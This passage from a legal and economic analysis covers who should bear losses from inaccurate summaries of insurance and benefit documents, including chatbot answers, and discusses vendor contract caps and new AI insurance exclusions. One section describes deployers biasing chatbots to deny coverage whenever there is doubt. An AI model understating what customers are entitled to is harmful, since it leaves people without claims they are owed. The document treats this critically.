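| Liang | AI company's app | No | There was none | Yes | None proved | Reader |

### Which factors track the outcomes

Nine of the disputes have a clear winner. Readers won six and lost three.

The kind of error best separates the cases the reader won from those the reader lost. The reader won in Fittro, Humphrey, Lee, T-Mobile and Moffatt, where the summary contradicted the policy or another of the company's own texts, and lost in Hertz and the Arkansas case, where the certificate left out an exclusion. Martin, in which a statute required the certificate, is the exception.

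Such a legal requirement also helps readers. Of the nine decided cases in the table, readers won all three in which the law clearly required the summary and three of the other six.

Readers are unlikely to recover their losses unless the issuer or its agent wrote the summary. Liang and the crane owner in Postlewait relied on summaries written by someone else, and lost. But Hertz and the Arkansas widow also lost, even though the insurer had written the certificate.

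Disclaimers did not reliably protect companies. Six of the nine decided cases involved one, and readers won three of those six. Whether the reader had the binding document explains almost nothing about the outcomes, because so few readers had it. Kenseth did have her certificate, but the court largely excused her for not consulting it. Whether a reader must prove harm depends mainly on the legal basis of the claim. Fittro, Humphrey's widow and Lee claimed under the insurance contract and did not have to prove harm, while Moffatt claimed for negligence and had to show a loss.

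The eleven well-known disputes are not a fair sample, because most people who receive a wrong summary never sue, and most courts would probably have decided T-Mobile the other way. Still, the comparison suggests that no court was applying a single rule, which is a reason to test three simple rules and compare the results that each would produce.

### The binding document governs and the reader bears the loss

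Under this rule, everyone with the same policy has the same cover, at a price the insurer set for it. Nobody gains from a misprint, and no court has to guess what someone would have done if the leaflet had been correct. Readers also have a reason to read the terms before they act.

But Schwarcz and colleagues found that looking often does not help. The rule also lets an issuer keep whatever it gains from an optimistic summary, such as a customer who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

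Fittro is a hard case for the rule, because it would have made her bear the loss for not reading a document nobody had given her.

### The summary governs when it is more favourable

Washington has this rule for long-term care insurance. It means the reader doesn't have to prove what other cover they would have bought, and it gives the issuer a strong reason to compare the summary with the policy.

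However, the payment has no connection with the loss, as Lee's unread certificate showed. The rule also invites the defensive drafting that Breyer feared.

The rule is hardest to defend in the case of Kathleen Sullivan's life insurance. Under that rule, her daughter would have received $582,600 because of a data-entry error, about 51 times what the insurer paid. But under the first rule, the family would have received nothing for the repeated false assurances.

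### The document governs, but the supplier pays the reliance loss

This rule keeps the policy's terms intact and compensates people for losses caused by the mistake. It also works when the summary's supplier did not issue the document. For example, a landlord can keep the lease as written while the company that misdescribed it compensates the tenant.

Its weakness is that injured readers can have trouble proving what they would have done otherwise, as Kenseth's case showed. If most of them cannot prove it, the supplier pays for only a small part of the harm.

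The trial judge in Amara shifted that burden by presuming harm to the whole class, but the U.S. Supreme Court required proof of actual harm for surcharge. A legislature could create such a presumption by statute, at least where the supplier wrote the summary and kept the records.

With that presumption, the third rule seems the best default, particularly for answers to individual questions, such as a chatbot's. The second rule seems better when a fixed document contradicts the terms, because the issuer had time to check it. Neither rule suits someone like Lee, who lost nothing by relying on the certificate but would have been left without cover after a disabling accident.

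### Who can catch the error most cheaply

Another approach is to place the loss on whoever could have prevented it at the least cost. Take the insurer from the earlier example, which sends 10,000 homeowners a summary that omits the vacancy exclusion. Each year 200 of them are away for more than 30 days, and the omission costs them £200 each on average, or £40,000 in total.

Suppose a specialist at the insurer can compare the summary with the policy in 40 hours, at £100 an hour, and has a 90 per cent chance of finding the omission. An owner can make the same comparison in 20 minutes, with that time worth £6, and has a 50 per cent chance of finding it.

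| Who checks | Cost of checking | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| The insurer, once | £4,000 | £4,000 | £8,000 |
| All 10,000 owners | £60,000 | £20,000 | £80,000 |
| Only the 200 travellers | £1,200 | £20,000 | £21,200 |

It is worse for every owner to check the policy than for none to. An average owner would spend £6 to avoid part of an expected loss of £4, so most people who don't check the policy are behaving sensibly.

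The travellers are different because each can spend £6 to save £100 on average, and they know their own plans when the insurer doesn't. With fewer than about 2,300 owners, leaving the checking to the travellers among them would cost less than paying for the specialist. But this assumes that travellers realise a long absence matters, which they would have learned from the exclusion that the summary left out.

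The insurer also needs a reason to spend the £4,000 on the check, and the first rule gives it almost none. Under the third, it faces two claims a year of £29,900 each, after deducting the £100 that each misled owner would have paid for better cover. The check is then well worth its cost, unless fewer than about one in 13 claimants can prove their loss.

In a different case, one owner who is about to leave for ten weeks uploads her policy to a general-purpose assistant, and its answer omits the exclusion. The insurer does not know the summary exists and cannot check it. If the owner checks the policy herself, the total is £106, made up of £6 for the check and £100 in remaining expected loss. If she asks the insurer instead, the total is £76, made up of £6 for her time, £50 for half an hour of a specialist's time, and £20 in remaining expected loss, given the same 90 per cent chance of success.

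On these figures, the cheapest arrangement is for the owner to ask and the insurer to answer. This supports having insurers give the kind of authoritative answer that Kenseth could not get from Dean. It also suggests that an owner who never asked should usually bear the loss, provided she had an easy way to ask.

The assistant's provider cannot review her answer either, but it can improve the system. If the expected loss averages £4 a question, an improvement that cuts it by a tenth saves 40p a question. If the improvement costs £1 million, the savings cover that cost after 2.5 million questions. But the savings go to users, so a provider that owes them nothing may not make the investment.

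All of these amounts are invented, and the insurer's advantage shrinks if its specialist misses more errors or each summary reaches fewer people.

### Amara's complexity argument and answers to single questions

Justice Breyer worried that a binding summary would push administrators to include every qualification. In a printed booklet, each added qualification takes some attention from every reader, including the thousands it does not apply to.

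A chatbot can easily write a separate answer for each person. Someone going abroad for ten weeks needs to know about the vacancy exclusion but not the limit on replacing locks. The answer can therefore be short and still include the qualification that matters. Much of Breyer's argument does not apply to this kind of summary.

A chatbot may not know the decisive fact, just as Detmer did not know about Kenseth's first operation. A deployer that fears liability can make the chatbot ask more questions, which would help, or make it tell everyone to consult the policy, which would leave readers to interpret the policy themselves.

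Binding answers would also threaten equal treatment. If a chatbot told one member that the plan covers 40 therapy visits and another that it covers 20, they would have different benefits because they worded a question differently. Breyer's other reasons, ERISA's wording and the separation of sponsor and administrator, don't depend on length and apply to a chatbot as much as to a booklet.

None of these points excuses a wrong answer. The Court added that its ruling did not let administrators avoid "providing complete and accurate summaries of plan terms". The complexity argument was about whether the summary should become the plan, and compensating people for losses they suffered by relying on the summary does not require treating it as the plan.

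### When the money comes from a shared fund

Paying one reader what a wrong summary promised may take money from other people. Suppose a pension fund has exactly enough money to pay 1,000 retirees $10,000 a year each, and no employer has to top it up. A wrong summary promises 50 of them an extra $2,000 a year. If the fund pays it, the extra $100,000 a year comes from the other 950 retirees, who each lose about $105 a year.

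If the summary promised all 1,000 retirees the extra $2,000, the fund could not honour the promise without new money, because the retirees would otherwise be paying for their own increase.

The choice of remedy therefore matters to people who are not in court. Reformation changes what the plan owes, so the plan pays. That was tolerable in Amara because CIGNA funded the trust behind the accounts. Surcharge makes the fiduciary who breached a duty pay, and equity courts used it to make both trusts and their beneficiaries whole. Surcharge is the fairer remedy for a fund with no employer behind it, but the Fourth and Sixth Circuits have removed it.

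An insurance company spreads the cost more thinly. Honouring the two burst-pipe claims each year would cost the home insurer £60,000, or £6 for each of its 10,000 policies. Owners who never travel would subsidise those who do. But if competitors prevent the insurer from raising premiums, some of the cost may fall on its shareholders, who can replace careless managers.

### Summaries that promise too little

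In all eleven disputes, the reader complained that a summary or answer had promised too much. Cases about summaries or answers that promise too little rarely reach a court because the people harmed don't know they have a claim.

Suppose the home insurer's leaflet gives the vacancy limit as 14 days when the policy allows 30. Each year, five owners have a pipe burst when their homes have been empty for between 14 and 30 days, and each burst causes £30,000 of damage. Two of the owners believe the leaflet and never claim. Those two lose £60,000 in total, and the insurer saves the same amount.

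Each of the three rules entitles these owners to coverage, but none helps an owner who never makes a claim. The policy covers them under the first and third rules, and the better text covers them under the second.

Making deployers liable only when a chatbot overstates the cover could make the problem worse. Suppose a deployer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a policy covers a £30,000 loss. If the chatbot says the loss is covered, the deployer may have to compensate the customer, at an expected cost of up to £3,000. If the chatbot wrongly says it isn't covered and the customer gives up, the deployer pays nothing. A company that wanted to limit its liability would therefore make the chatbot say no whenever there was any doubt.

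Lawsuits will not correct this, so somebody has to look for the victims, or the insurer will profit from its own mistake. An insurer that discovers its chatbot wrongly answered "no" can search its chat records for everyone who received that answer and invite them to claim. A regulator could require that search, and could test chatbots with questions whose correct answer is yes.

### Passing the loss to the AI vendor

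A deployer that compensates a customer may try to recover the money from the AI model's supplier, normally through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's liability. Paige Cheasley of the broker Gallagher describes this recourse as "a behind-the-scenes kind of story", because the customer-facing company has to pay first (Urosevic, 2026, *When AI gets it wrong, the company holds the bag*).

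Standard contracts offer customers little recourse for a wrong answer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* commit the company to defending business customers against claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property, but not against claims that an answer was wrong. The company does not warrant that outputs are accurate or complete. It excludes liability for indirect losses and caps the rest at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

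The terms also require the customer to warn its users that factual statements "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy". An insurer that builds a chatbot on the model must therefore tell policyholders to do the kind of checking that the tribunal in Moffatt thought an airline's customers should not have to do. The warning might help the insurer in court, but the policyholder did not agree to Anthropic's terms.

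The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has similar provisions and makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating accuracy. It also requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI, so if a policyholder sued OpenAI over an answer from the insurer's chatbot, the insurer would generally have to cover OpenAI's costs. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend the company's own indemnity to output, but again only for intellectual property claims.

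*AI insurance gap*, by the law firm Honigman, gives the example of a business that pays its AI vendor $100,000 a year and can recover no more than that, whatever the damage. If that business's chatbot misread an exclusion and 50 customers lost $30,000 each, the vendor would owe at most one fifteenth of the $1.5 million. To recover even that, the business would have to prove that the vendor had broken a promise, and the vendor never promised accuracy. Honigman adds that most vendors' caps also apply to their indemnities. Anthropic and OpenAI exempt their indemnities from the cap, but this does not help with a wrong summary.

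The vendor has a reasonable case for limiting its liability. It does not know which policy the insurer uploaded or how the insurer tested the chatbot, and a fee of a few cents an answer cannot cover a £30,000 repair. But only the vendor can correct a fault in the model. A large insurer might negotiate a higher cap for errors that recur after the insurer has reported them, since the vendor can control those.

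### Insurance for wrong answers

A deployer can also insure against its mistakes. Until recently most liability policies did not mention AI, so they covered an AI error if they would have covered the same error by a person. Insurers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that this coverage is now ending, partly because one faulty system can produce thousands of identical claims.

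Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a costly chatbot error. If the errors are independent, the insurer will receive about ten claims a year and seldom more than 20. If every company uses the same model, and the 1 per cent is the chance of a serious flaw in that model, the insurer will receive no claims in most years and 1,000 in one year out of a hundred. The average is the same, but the bad year could bankrupt the insurer.

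In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). A person who relies on a wrong benefits summary usually suffers a purely financial loss, which falls outside all three categories, so the exclusion removes little cover that a deployer had for such claims. It matters more for a case like the Munich one, because personal and advertising injury normally includes defamation.

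Errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes, is more important here, as is fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who run benefit plans. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion for both, and National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints it in full. The exclusion removes cover for claims arising from any content created with AI, which would include an AI-drafted SPD. It also applies to promises and representations "actually or allegedly made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent", so a company in Air Canada's position would have no cover under such a policy.

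Nobody yet knows how many policies contain these exclusions. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the marketplace Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2,369 of them in force. Some concerned errors and omissions cover. The headline of a later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), describes the filing records as policies, so it is a summary that contradicts the text it summarizes. An insurer must file an exclusion before using it, but several insurers have said they have no current plans to use theirs, according to Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology*. In Canada, Cheasley said in June that she had not yet seen specific AI exclusions in commercial policies.

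Specialist cover is available. The start-up Testudo planned a policy for third parties' financial losses from misstatements in AI output, aimed at companies that use vendors' systems for purposes such as customer service (Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). It launched in January 2026. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that Armilla, another specialist, requires continuing assessments of the model's quality. This condition could have some of the same effect as a liability rule, because the deployer must keep checking the system to stay insured.

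An insurance exclusion does not change what a deployer owes its customers. A large insurer or airline can pay from its own funds, and having to do so may lead it to check its chatbot more carefully. A small benefits administrator may be unable to pay. If it has $200,000 and no insurance, and ten members each prove a loss of $50,000, they will recover 40 per cent of their losses and bear the rest themselves, even though the administrator is legally liable for the full amount.
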